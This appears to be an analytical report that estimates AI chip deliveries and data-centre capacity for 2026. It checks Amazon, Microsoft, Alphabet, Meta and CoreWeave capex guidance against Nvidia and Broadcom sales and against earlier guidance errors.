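Microsoft and Meta have a few billion dollars left, which is about right for server assembly, storage, network switches from other companies and some AMD chips. Most of Alphabet's and Amazon's AI equipment doesn't come from Nvidia, so Nvidia's results can't confirm it.

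Forecasters can check the estimate for Alphabet against the sales of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. They divide Broadcom's revenue from AI chips by estimated prices to get a number of TPUs. This number is less precise than the one for Nvidia's chips. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90% range is 580,000 to 797,000 for Nvidia's H100 and H200 together, and 184,000 to 443,000 for the TPU v5e.

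Counting TPUs also misses most of the growth in computing power. Google received about 2.2 million TPUs in 2024, or roughly 550,000 a quarter, and about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of less than half. But the average TPU had a third of the computing power of an H100 in 2024 and 2.5 times that of an H100 in late 2026, so the TPUs from the third quarter of 2026 provided nearly three times as much computing power as all the TPUs from 2024.

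Google no longer gets all the TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the year's production. If that share applied to the third quarter, Google received 640,000 to 720,000 of that quarter's TPUs. Its remaining $14 billion to $20 billion then comes to between $19,000 and $31,000 per TPU, including the server and network.

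Broadcom planned to deliver 1 GW to Anthropic in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. If Anthropic's $21 billion covers that gigawatt, it is paying about $35,000 per chip. Google paid about $6,000 per TPU in 2025, so Anthropic's price presumably includes complete racks. A forecaster who divided the $21 billion by $6,000 would get 3.5 million TPUs instead of 600,000.

No supplier's accounts provide a similar check on Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI is relatively confident that more than 2 million Trainium2 chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 combined, but it enters the same 125,000 for each of the first three quarters of 2024, which suggests that it had little evidence of the timing. Amazon is also still buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers. Nvidia announced in August that AWS would deploy another 2 million GPUs over eight quarters, or about 250,000 a quarter.

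### The total for 2026

Capital spending guidance implied that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would buy $300 billion to $430 billion of AI equipment in 2026. Chip makers' sales give a second estimate.

Excluding Oracle, Nvidia's $210 billion of hyperscale sales comes to about $183 billion. Customers also have to buy some equipment from other suppliers. Nvidia puts its revenue opportunity for Blackwell at $25 billion per gigawatt, nearly all of the $26 billion in equipment that a gigawatt of IT power needs. By Bernstein's breakdown, a customer that bought only GPUs from Nvidia would spend about two thirds of its equipment budget there. At these two shares, Nvidia's $183 billion corresponds to between $190 billion and $270 billion of equipment.

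At the third quarter's pace, the total for TPUs would be 3.2 million a year, and some analysts forecast more than 4 million for 2026. Subtracting Anthropic's 600,000 leaves 2.6 million to 3.4 million for Google. Epoch AI expects Google's total TPU-related spending to be several times what it pays for the chips, so a reasonable range for the full cost per TPU is $20,000 to $35,000.

Amazon was installing about 570,000 AI chips a quarter. If 175,000 to 250,000 of those were Nvidia GPUs and the rest were Trainium, Amazon was adding 1.3 million to 1.6 million Trainium chips a year. At the lower cost per gigawatt of custom chips, a Trainium2 and its surrounding equipment would cost about $17,000, and a newer version might cost as much as a TPU.

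| Equipment bought by the four companies in 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nvidia systems | $190–270bn |
| Google's TPU systems | $50–120bn |
| Amazon's Trainium systems | $20–55bn |
| Total from chip makers' sales | $260–445bn |
| Total from capex guidance | $300–430bn |

The two totals agree, but the sales range is so wide that agreement was likely. The check would still have revealed a large mistake. For example, treating the whole $740 billion of guidance as AI equipment would have produced an estimate two thirds above the top of the sales range.

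Gigawatt targets can also be checked against Nvidia's sales. Nvidia expects neoclouds' installed capacity to grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2025 to 8 GW a year later. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the extra 5 GW would bring Nvidia $125 billion. Its sales to customers other than hyperscalers should reach about $173 billion in fiscal 2027, so there are enough chips for neoclouds to reach 8 GW.

### Limits set by packaging and memory

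Chip makers' capacity also limits how much next year's capex can buy. In August, Nvidia's customers were forecasting enough purchases to double its revenue in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), but Nvidia said it could supply only about 70% growth. By November it had raised that to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If customers' budgets assume a doubling and Nvidia's sales grow by 75%, customers will get an eighth less than they planned.

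Memory is one of the main constraints. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and only three large companies make them. NVIDIA called memory prices extreme and expected them to rise further in 2027, with supply remaining a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

Nvidia has responded by reserving supply years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory, according to 권 and 황 (2026), *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신[컨콜종합]*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives the memory portion. By November, the commitments had reached $390 billion.

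These commitments are large enough to support the outlook. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. At the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia expects, producing those goods would cost $200 billion to $207 billion, about half of what it has committed. But the commitments cover several years, and suppliers can still deliver late.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. TPUs and Trainium chips need it too, so more capacity for one chip maker can leave less for another. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI said that Google had to buy large numbers of GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia has announced plans to expand manufacturing with packaging companies such as Amkor and Siliconware and with makers of the boards that chips sit on, such as Ibiden and Unimicron. That suggests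 Nvidia sees these steps as a constraint, but we can't estimate a number of chips from a list of partners.

Nvidia's revenue will also grow faster than the gigawatts it supplies. The company puts its revenue opportunity at $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, 60% more than for Blackwell. At Blackwell's rate, data centre revenue of about $393 billion in fiscal 2027 corresponds to roughly 16 GW. If revenue then grew by 75% and all systems sold in fiscal 2028 were Rubins, it would correspond to about 17 GW. The actual increase should be larger, because Nvidia already sells some Rubins and not every customer will buy the full set of products behind the $40 billion figure. Even so, raising the gigawatt estimate by 75% would make it far too high.

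### When the two sides disagree

A gap between the estimate and chip makers' sales in a single quarter may only reflect timing. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to them, before the hyperscaler has the finished server. Companies that report capex as cash record it even later, since Nvidia's customers were taking about 60 days to pay in mid-2026. If hyperscalers' capex lags Nvidia's sales by a full quarter, their July to September spending corresponds to $49 billion of Nvidia's products instead of $60 billion. Gaps of up to about 20% are therefore weak evidence of an error until a forecaster has compared four quarters.

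Nvidia's own inventory isn't counted in this comparison because it hasn't been sold, but it affects how quickly sales can grow. It stood at $32 billion at the end of July 2026, up from $21 billion six months earlier. Epoch AI describes the earlier figure as about 30% of a quarter's sales, which understates its size because inventory is valued at cost and sales at the selling price. Nvidia's sales in the May to July quarter cost it about $24 billion to produce, so $32 billion was about four months' worth. Nvidia had built up much of this inventory to prepare for Rubin.

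If inferred purchases are still well above sales after a year, the capex estimate is too high. The AI share is the first assumption to lower because it is the weakest. Lowering the estimate of chips per gigawatt would not close the gap, because the comparison is in dollars.

The estimate based on capex may be too high for Amazon. Its capex implies that it spent $26 billion to $41 billion on AI equipment in the third quarter. Subtracting its purchases from Nvidia leaves $17 billion to $32 billion for about 395,000 Trainium chips, or at least $43,000 each. That is more than Anthropic appears to pay for a TPU rated much higher than a Trainium2. Even at $35,000 per Trainium, Amazon's AI equipment would total about $23 billion, which is below that range. Assuming 250,000 Nvidia GPUs a quarter instead of 175,000 raises the total only to about $24 billion at Blackwell prices. Amazon may be paying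 for equipment that it will install later, but until there is evidence of that, the bottom of its range is the better estimate.

Chip makers' sales can exceed the purchases inferred from capex without contradicting the estimate, since other buyers may have taken the rest. Some of those buyers are hard to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China in 2024 and 2025. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, so some chips that Nvidia counts under other customers are used by Microsoft or Meta.

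Chip makers' revenue deserves more weight than capex in estimating the industry total, because it requires no guess about spending on warehouses or ordinary servers. Capex is more useful for dividing that total between companies, particularly for Microsoft and Meta. If the five hyperscalers' inferred purchases from Nvidia add up to $250 billion in a year when Nvidia sold them $210 billion, it is better to take most of the $40 billion excess from the estimates for Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, whose purchases are the least certain, than to cut every estimate by 16%. A uniform cut would treat Amazon's estimate as if it were as reliable as Microsoft's.

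## How accurate the guidance was in 2025 and 2026

A company's results show whether it spent what it had told investors to expect. The signed error of a forecast is:

> error = (outcome − midpoint of guidance) ÷ midpoint of guidance

A positive error means the guidance was too low.

### The large companies in 2025

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent well above their first guidance for 2025.

| Company | January or February | July | October | Outcome | Error of first guidance | Error of last guidance |
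|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $105bn (implied) | about $118bn (implied) | about $125bn | $128bn | +22% | +2% |
| Alphabet | about $75bn | about $85bn | $91–93bn | $91.4bn | +22% | −1% |
| Meta | $60–65bn | $66–72bn | $70–72bn | $72.2bn | +16% | +2% |
| Total (midpoints) | $243bn | $273bn | $288bn | $292bn | +20% | +1% |

Amazon's first two figures come from statements about its rate of spending. In February 2025, it called the $26.3 billion it spent in its latest quarter representative of the year ahead, which implies $105 billion over four quarters. In July, it said much the same about the second quarter's $31.4 billion for the rest of the year. Meta also revised its guidance in April, to between $64 billion and $72 billion. Meta (2026) reported in January that it had spent $72.22 billion, just above that range.

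The combined error fell from 20% at the start of the year to 7% in July and 1% in October. Much of that improvement is automatic, because three quarters of the year's spending has already happened by late October. The October guidance implied that the three companies would spend about $84 billion in the fourth quarter, and they spent about $88 billion, 5% more. Amazon spent 9% more than its guidance implied for that quarter, Meta 6% more and Alphabet 2% less.

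The gap between first guidance and actual spending was $49 billion. If three quarters of that went into AI data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt, a forecaster who took the first guidance at face value missed about 1 GW.

Microsoft gave no capex figure in its guidance for calendar 2025, when it spent about $118 billion. In July 2025 it expected capex to grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, when it grew 58%. In October it said growth would be faster instead, and capex grew about 65%. The July guidance was therefore also too low, but the exact error can't be calculated because Microsoft gave no growth rate.

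### The large companies in 2026

The companies have not yet reported the fourth quarter of 2026, so the error in their guidance can't be calculated yet. The last column of the next table shows how far the guidance has moved so far.

| Company | First guidance for 2026 | Later guidance | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200bn (February) | about $220bn (as of October) | +10% |
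| Microsoft | about $190bn (April) | about $175bn (July), about $170bn (October) | −11% |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn (February) | $195–205bn (July) | +11% |
| Meta | $115–135bn (January) | $125–145bn (April), $130–145bn (July), $135–145bn (October) | +12% |
| Total (midpoints) | $695bn | $730bn | +5% |

Microsoft looks like the exception mainly because of an accounting change. Longer assumed building lives, which turned finance leases into rent, account for $15 billion of its $20 billion reduction. Under the old rule, its October figure would be about $185 billion, 3% below April's, and the total for the four companies would be up 7%.

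Meta's last two revisions raised only the bottom of the range. In July, Meta (2026) described its change as narrowing the range from $125–145 billion, and in October it raised the bottom again, to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Both revisions raised the midpoint, but Meta never suggested that it might spend more than $145 billion. In 2025, too, Meta raised only the bottom of the range after April, leaving the top at $72 billion. Forecasters who track midpoints should therefore check which end of the range has moved.

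Spending through September gives an early test of the October guidance.

| Company | Spent January–September | Third quarter | Left for the fourth quarter | Change needed from the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $172bn | $75.9bn | about $48bn | −37% |
| Microsoft | $118.1bn | $45.2bn | about $52bn | +15% |
| Alphabet | $132bn | $51.4bn | $63–73bn | +23% to +42% |
| Meta | $85.8bn | $34.9bn | $49–59bn | +41% to +70% |

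Amazon's nine-month figure is its $210.7 billion for the twelve months to September minus the roughly $38 billion it spent in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon seems likely to exceed $220 billion in 2026 unless some third-quarter spending was a one-off, such as early payments.

Meta, by contrast, may fall short of its October guidance. Its third-quarter capex was nearly double that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), but only 12% above the second quarter's. In 2025, Meta's capex rose 14% from the third quarter to the fourth. The same increase in 2026 would bring the year's total to about $126 billion, which is $9 billion below the bottom of the October range and almost exactly at the midpoint of the January range.

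Meta's accounts payable rose from $8.9 billion to $15.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its cash flow statement shows that none of the increase came from day-to-day operations, so most of it was probably for equipment that Meta had received but not paid for. Meta counts capex when it pays, so paying these bills will add to its later capex. But $7 billion covers no more than half of the increase in capex that Meta needs. Meta also set the new minimum three weeks into the quarter, presumably knowing its delivery schedule, so a total near $135 billion is more likely than one near $145 billion, and a miss is quite possible.

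If all four companies repeated their third-quarter spending in the fourth, Amazon would finish 13% above its guidance, Microsoft 4% below, Alphabet 8% below and Meta 14% below. Their total would be about $715 billion, 2% below the combined midpoint of their guidance. Guidance for the group is safer to use than guidance for one company, at least when the errors differ in direction, as they may this year. In 2025 the errors were all in the same direction, so combining the companies did not make the guidance more accurate.

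The large companies' guidance was clearly too low at the start of 2025. It was probably too low at the start of 2026 too, but by less, and by October it no longer erred in a consistent direction.

### CoreWeave's cut in November 2025

CoreWeave, by contrast, lowered its 2025 capex guidance. On its August *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), it kept the range at $20 billion to $23 billion and warned that much of the spending would fall in the fourth quarter. Three months later it cut the range to $12 billion to $14 billion because a third-party developer was late with a building, but it hardly changed its power target.

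| | August 2025 | November 2025 | Change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex for the year | $20–23bn | $12–14bn | −40% | $14.9bn |
| Active power at year-end | over 900 MW | over 850 MW | −6% | over 850 MW |
| Capex still to come after June | $15.2–18.2bn | $7.2–9.2bn | −51% | $10.1bn |
| Power still to add after June | 430 MW | 380 MW | −12% | 380 MW |

CoreWeave's capex came in 31% below its August guidance, and its active power came in 6% below. Capex was 15% above the November guidance, and active power was on target.

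The 40% cut in capex and the 6% cut in power differ partly because the year-end power figure includes everything CoreWeave was already running, while capex starts from zero each January. The last two rows remove what the company had done by June. That doubles the cut in power to 12% but also deepens the cut in capex, so most of the gap remains.

Most of the rest comes from CoreWeave's practice of leaving equipment out of capex until it enters service. In November, CoreWeave told investors that a matching rise in construction in progress would mostly offset the lower capex. That is roughly what happened. Construction in progress grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter and $2.5 billion in the fourth:

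> $10.1 billion of capex + $5.3 billion of construction in progress = $15.4 billion

The August guidance had implied $16.7 billion for the same six months. If CoreWeave had expected construction in progress to stay level, its purchases fell only 8% short of plan, much closer to the 12% shortfall in megawatts. The annual results from CoreWeave (2026) show that net property and equipment rose by $18.6 billion over the whole year and depreciation was about $2.5 billion. The company therefore acquired roughly $21 billion of assets that year, also more than the $14.9 billion of capex it reported.

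CoreWeave's cash payments for property and equipment also showed no slowdown. They rose from about $1.8 billion in the second quarter to $3.3 billion in the third, while capex fell from $2.9 billion to $1.9 billion (CoreWeave, 2025).

CoreWeave still added power nearly on schedule, probably because it counts some power as active before it moves the equipment out of construction in progress. Both power targets were also minimums. If CoreWeave privately expected 950 MW in August, the true reduction was twice the published one.

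In November, dividing the $8.5 billion cut in CoreWeave's capex guidance by $38 billion per gigawatt would have lowered a forecast of its power capacity at the end of 2025 by about 220 MW. CoreWeave lowered its published power target by 50 MW and met the new target. For a company that defines capex this way, the power target is a much better guide than the capex guidance when the two imply different amounts of capacity.

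CoreWeave also worked through the delay more unevenly than it had predicted. It said most of the postponed capex would land in the first quarter of 2026, but fourth-quarter capex was $8.2 billion, above the $5.3 billion to $7.3 billion implied by its new guidance. Some of the equipment evidently entered service early. Construction in progress was still $9.6 billion at the end of March, as new purchases replaced the equipment that had entered service.

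CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, argued that such delays would matter less as the company grew. A late 100 MW building equals 17% of the 590 MW that CoreWeave had running in September 2025 but only 5% of 1.85 GW. The effect of a delay will shrink more slowly than those percentages suggest, because CoreWeave's new sites are also getting larger. In 2026 CoreWeave's guidance has been too low, and capex rose more than any other line of the August forecast, as a Bernstein analyst noted in Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026).

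### How outside forecasters did

In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh (2025) of the credit research firm CreditSights forecast in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that capex for the five largest hyperscalers would be about $443 billion in 2025 and $602 billion in 2026.

The 2025 figure was almost exactly right, though this was not a hard test because only one quarter was left to forecast. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion, and Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November, for a total of about $445 billion.

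The $602 billion forecast for 2026 includes Oracle, so comparing it with the four companies' $730 billion would understate the error. Even if Oracle spends no more than in 2025, the five-company total is $765 billion, 27% above the forecast. The total also needs correcting for Microsoft's leases. Chalfin and Pugh put Microsoft's capex at 45% of its revenue in the latest quarter, which matches the $34.9 billion that includes finance leases. Adding back the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft has since stopped counting brings the total to $780 billion and the error to 30%. Growth in Oracle's spending would increase the error further.

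Chalfin and Pugh wrongly expected spending growth to halve, from 73% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. Current guidance implies growth of at least 72% in 2026.

Their forecast looks better in gigawatts. They estimated that about 75% of the 2026 total, or $450 billion, would go on AI infrastructure, which pays for 11.8 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. The same share of $765 billion is $574 billion, which pays for 15.1 GW at that cost, an error of about 27%. If every company's equipment prices rose as much as Microsoft's appear to have done, the cost would be $44 billion per gigawatt and the same money would pay for only 13.0 GW, an error of about 10%. Buyers may not all have faced the same increase, so the true error is probably between 10% and 27%.

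Analysts were further off on Meta. In October 2025 they forecast $97 billion for 2026, according to Newsday. The article calls this Meta's "expenses", but Meta's total expenses were already $118 billion in 2025, so the number must be capex. The midpoint of Meta's first 2026 guidance, three months later, was 29% higher. If Meta spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, its capex for the year will be 24% above the analysts' forecast.

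Forecasts for CoreWeave also tended to be too low. The company said that its 2026 capex would be well over double that of 2025. From this, Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026* (2025) estimated nearly $30 billion, at least $7 billion less than CoreWeave now expects.

Outside forecasts made before a company publishes its first guidance deserve little weight once that guidance is out. In both of the large-company cases, the company's own first figure for 2026 was also low, but it was closer to the latest figure than the outside forecasts were.

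### Which errors change a compute forecast

Capital spending can differ from guidance because a company buys more or fewer machines than planned, pays different prices, receives them at a different time, or changes what it counts as capital spending. The total doesn't show which of these happened, but they affect computing power differently.

| Reason for the change | Example | Change in capex | Effect on AI capacity |
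|---|---|---|---|
| More volume | Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | +$49bn | about 1 GW more, if nearly all of it was volume |
| Higher prices | Microsoft, April 2026 | +$25bn | none |
| Later delivery | Microsoft, October 2026 | −$5bn | about 0.1 GW moves into 2027 |
| New definition | Microsoft, July 2026 | −$15bn | none |

The first row rests on a judgement, because none of the three companies said how much of its 2025 overspending came from higher prices and how much from extra volume. Extra volume is the most natural explanation, since the price of AI chips per watt was fairly stable and Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by about two thirds.

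The upward revisions in 2026 are harder to interpret because equipment prices may account for them. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have raised their first guidance by a combined $55 billion, or 11%. If equipment makes up two thirds of their budgets and its price rose by 23%, the price increase alone would add 15%. The January and February figures presumably already included some of that increase, so the companies aren't necessarily buying fewer machines than they had planned. But a forecaster has no good reason to count the $55 billion as another gigawatt of capacity.

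Whether a timing error matters depends on the question. CoreWeave's late building limited what customers could run in November 2025 but had almost no effect on what they could run a year later. If a data center slips from December to January, the company gains capacity in January that the new year's capex did not pay for, so a forecaster who divides each year's spending by a cost per gigawatt will get both years wrong.

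Changes of definition are the easiest source of error to correct and probably the easiest to miss. SiliconANGLE (2026) compared CoreWeave's 2026 guidance of $30 billion to $35 billion with $10.31 billion for 2025, which makes spending appear to triple. The 2025 figure is cash paid, but the guidance uses CoreWeave's own measure of capex. CoreWeave reported $14.9 billion of capex for 2025, so the guidance implies a 2.2-fold increase.

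It is best to remove the effects of changes in definitions and prices first, then decide how much of the remaining change is due to timing. By this method, Microsoft's apparent 11% cut since April is a delay affecting about 3% of the year's spending.

### Incentives to guide low and announce high

Large companies have some reason to set their initial spending guidance low, because investors worry about how much cash AI spending consumes. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and Amazon's shares fell after its October results. A company that expects to spend $140 billion can say $125 billion in January and raise the figure later, when it can also report revenue growth.

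Cutting guidance can also hurt a company's share price. *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 6% in after-hours trading on the day it cut its guidance, even though the affected customer had kept the full value of its contract. *CoreWeave tumbles as FY25 guidance cut overshadows blockbuster Q3 growth* (2025) reports that management described the cut as a matter of timing, with no loss of demand.

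The revisions don't prove that any company guided low on purpose. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta revised their 2025 and 2026 guidance at least twelve times, and raised the midpoint every time. Twelve increases in a row would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance if the first guidance was an honest best estimate and the revisions were independent, but they weren't independent. All three companies sell into the same boom and buy from the same suppliers, so a single surprise in demand or memory prices affects all of them at once. The revisions over those two years are therefore closer to two independent observations than to twelve.

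Companies have different incentives when they announce power targets than when they issue capex guidance. A company that announces 10 GW for the end of the decade may find it easier to attract lenders, reserve chips and get a utility to plan a connection. It faces little immediate penalty if the campus opens late or ends up smaller. Capex guidance for the current year can be checked against the company's accounts within months, which limits how far it can stray in either direction. CoreWeave's year-end power target is more like capex guidance, because the company reports active power every quarter.

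CoreWeave also depends more on things outside its control, because it rents nearly all its buildings. A delay by one landlord shifted 40% of a year's capex. Amazon or Alphabet can absorb a delay of that size because they have dozens of other projects. Optimism may therefore explain little of the larger error in CoreWeave's guidance.

### What happened in a weaker year

A correction based on 2025 and 2026 would assume that the boom continues. Meta's guidance for 2023 shows the errors reversing.

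| Date of guidance | Capex expected in 2023 | Error against the outcome of $28.1bn |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $34–39bn | −23% |
| November 2022 | $34–37bn | −21% |
| February 2023 | $30–33bn | −11% |
| July 2023 | $27–30bn | −1% |
| October 2023 | $27–29bn | about 0 |

Meta's revenue had shrunk in 2022 and its shares had fallen steeply. It laid off staff, cancelled several data centre projects and moved to a cheaper building design. By July 2023 it also cited savings on non-AI servers, and delays in projects and deliveries that pushed spending into 2024.

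The next table puts that year beside the others, using only the guidance Meta gave in January or February.

| Year | Guidance at the start of the year | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $29–34bn | $32.0bn | +2% |
| 2023 | $30–33bn | $28.1bn | −11% |
| 2024 | $30–37bn | $39.2bn | +17% |
| 2025 | $60–65bn | $72.2bn | +16% |
| 2026 | $115–135bn | $121–145bn (range of plausible totals) | −3% to +16% |

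The average error for the four finished years is +6%, about a third of the average for 2024 and 2025 alone. A forecaster who adds 15% or 20% to every January figure is assuming another year like those two.

Even 2023 was a mild test for forecasts of AI compute, because Meta cut spending on buildings and ordinary servers but kept buying accelerators. Its AI capacity therefore fell much less short of plan than its capex did. If demand for AI itself weakened, the savings would have to come from accelerators, and Microsoft's finance chief has said that orders for these are among the quickest to slow. AI compute could then miss a forecast by more than capex does, which has not happened in any of the years above.

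## Combining the estimates into a forecast with a range

Chip makers will probably deliver about 28 million H100e of AI chips in 2026, a little over twice as much computing power as in 2025. A reasonable 90% range is 20 million to 39 million. The central figure comes from comparing estimates of 31 million based on spending, 28 million based on chip sales and 26 million based on gigawatts.

### Additions and stock

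Additions are the computing power that chip makers deliver in a period, and the stock is everything they have delivered so far. The invented example below starts with a stock of 2 million H100e.

| Year | Added | Stock at year-end | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 6 million | | |
| 2 | 10 million | 16 million | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 3 | 25 million | 41 million | 2.5× | 2.6× |
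| 4 | 25 million | 66 million | 1.0× | 1.6× |

While additions grow at a steady rate, the stock grows at nearly the same rate, so the two rates are easy to confuse. They diverge when growth in additions slows; in year 4, additions don't grow at all, but the stock still grows by 60%. Capex pays for additions, so forecasters should compare capex growth with growth in additions.

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. That implies a stock of 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and additions of 13.3 million during 2025. The 2025 additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, so about 4.9 million were added in 2024.

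Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, while Li's 2.6-fold growth in computing power describes the stock in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying the 13.3 million added in 2025 by 2.5 gives 33 million for 2026. Multiplying the stock of 20 million instead would wrongly put additions at 50 million.

Retired chips hardly affect these numbers, because even scrapping every chip sold before 2024 would have cut the stock at the end of 2025 by less than a tenth.

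The delay between delivery and operation matters more. About 16 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to start running, or 12 million if they take two.

### From spending growth to compute growth

The simplest forecast needs only two growth rates:

> growth in additions = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will rise from about $410 billion in 2025 to as much as $740 billion in 2026, which is 1.8 times the 2025 total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power per dollar of AI chips has historically improved by about 30% a year. Its separate analysis of leading AI supercomputers supports that rate. Their performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5 times a year, while their hardware cost doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9 times a year. This implies that performance per dollar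 rose about 33% a year.

> 1.8 × 1.3 = 2.35
>
> 13.3 million × 2.35 = 31 million H100e

The $740 billion is the top of the companies' guidance. If we instead use the $715 billion implied by their third-quarter pace and add the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft stopped counting, growth is 1.78 times, nearly the same.

Total capex may also grow at a different rate from AI spending. Suppose $100 billion of the 2025 total was unrelated to AI and stayed level in 2026. AI spending would then rise from $310 billion to $640 billion, a factor of 2.1. But if higher component prices also added 15% to the cost of a gigawatt, real growth would fall back to a factor of 1.8. Both adjustments are imprecise, but they roughly cancel out.

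The gain per dollar is the weaker input because it varies with chip generations. In 2025, hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70% while additions grew 2.7-fold, which implies a gain of about 60%. Some of that came from the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and some probably came from companies spending a larger part of their budgets on AI. Using the same 60% gain for 2026 would also make the calculation circular, because it comes from the growth in chip sales that the forecast is supposed to predict.

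The gain in 2026 is probably below 30%. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no revenue from its Rubin chips by the end of July, and describes the period as a possible lull between generations. Blackwells already made up most of Nvidia's sales when the year began. The 31 million figure is therefore more likely too high than too low.

### What sales in the first half imply

By December 2026, a forecaster can replace part of the forecast with actual sales. Epoch AI's figures put the stock at about 12 million H100 equivalents in mid-2025. Growth of 2.6 times brings it to 31 million in mid-2026. Chip makers added about 11 million of these in the first half of 2026, 2.1 times the roughly 5.3 million they added in the first half of 2025.

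Subtracting one large estimate from another magnifies rounding errors. Depending on how the published figures were rounded, the difference of 11 million could be anywhere from 9 million to 14 million. The evidence for slower growth is therefore only suggestive, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* still gives a growth rate of 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second half of its fiscal year should be about 1.4 times that in the first half. Shipments of Google's TPUs are growing faster. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

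If TPUs supplied 2 million H100e in the first half and 4 million in the second, and all other chips grew in line with Nvidia's revenue, the second half would add about 17 million H100e, bringing the year's total to 28 million. This is the best of the three estimates because it depends least on assumptions about budgets.

### Building the forecast from gigawatts

We can also estimate total gigawatts from capital spending by adding other buyers' spending to that of the four large companies. The four companies' AI equipment budget was $300 billion to $430 billion, with a midpoint of $365 billion. An equipment cost of $28 billion per gigawatt of IT power allows for some price increases and some cheaper custom chips.

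| Buyer | IT power bought in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | 13 GW | $365 billion at $28 billion per gigawatt |
| Neoclouds | 5 GW | Nvidia's expectation of growth from 3 to 8 GW |
| Chinese companies | about 2 GW | a tenth of the world total |
| Oracle | at least 1 GW | its equipment purchases in 2025 |
| SpaceX | 0.7 GW | growth of Colossus 2 |
| Total | about 22 GW | |

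The Chinese share comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States. The table leaves out governments, universities and most companies elsewhere, so its total is probably a little low.

A gigawatt of the chips on sale in 2026 provides roughly 1.17 million H100e, if Blackwells use about 70% of the power, TPUs 22% and Trainium chips the rest. At that rate, 22 GW provides about 26 million H100e.

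The method can be tested on 2025. If half of the four companies' $410 billion went on AI equipment, as in the 2026 estimate, they bought nearly 8 GW at $26 billion per gigawatt, and Oracle bought about 1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Dividing by that share gives a world total of about 12.5 GW, or 13.5 million H100e at the average H100e per gigawatt of CoreWeave's 2025 additions. The figure from Epoch AI's sales data is 13.3 million. The inputs are too uncertain to expect so close a match, since the AI share of spending alone could be a tenth too high or too low.

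Scaling up by 71% in 2026 would give 20 GW instead of 22 GW. The lower figure leaves about 6 GW for all buyers outside the five hyperscalers combined, but neoclouds and Chinese companies alone appear to need 7 GW, so the hyperscalers' share of new chips has probably stopped rising.

### Reconciling published gigawatt totals

The central estimate of 28 million H100e corresponds to about 24 GW of IT power delivered in 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the ones that start in 2026 are those sold from October 2025 to September 2026, which total about 23 million H100e, or 20 GW.

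| Source | Gigawatts | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, delivered | 24 | IT power for all AI chips sold in 2026 |
| Central estimate, switched on | 20 | IT power for all AI chips that start running in 2026 |
| Nvidia's revenue | 16 | Nvidia systems sold in its fiscal 2027 |
| Creative Strategies | 12 | GPUs deployed in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | over 10 | Power drawn by the chips alone, for the whole stock of early 2026 |

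The lowest power figure in the table covers the most chips, but it leaves out servers, networks and cooling. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which counts more than 15 million H100e sold over several years. Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the comparable figure for whole sites would be more than 20 GW. That fits with Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts worldwide use at tens of gigawatts in July 2026.

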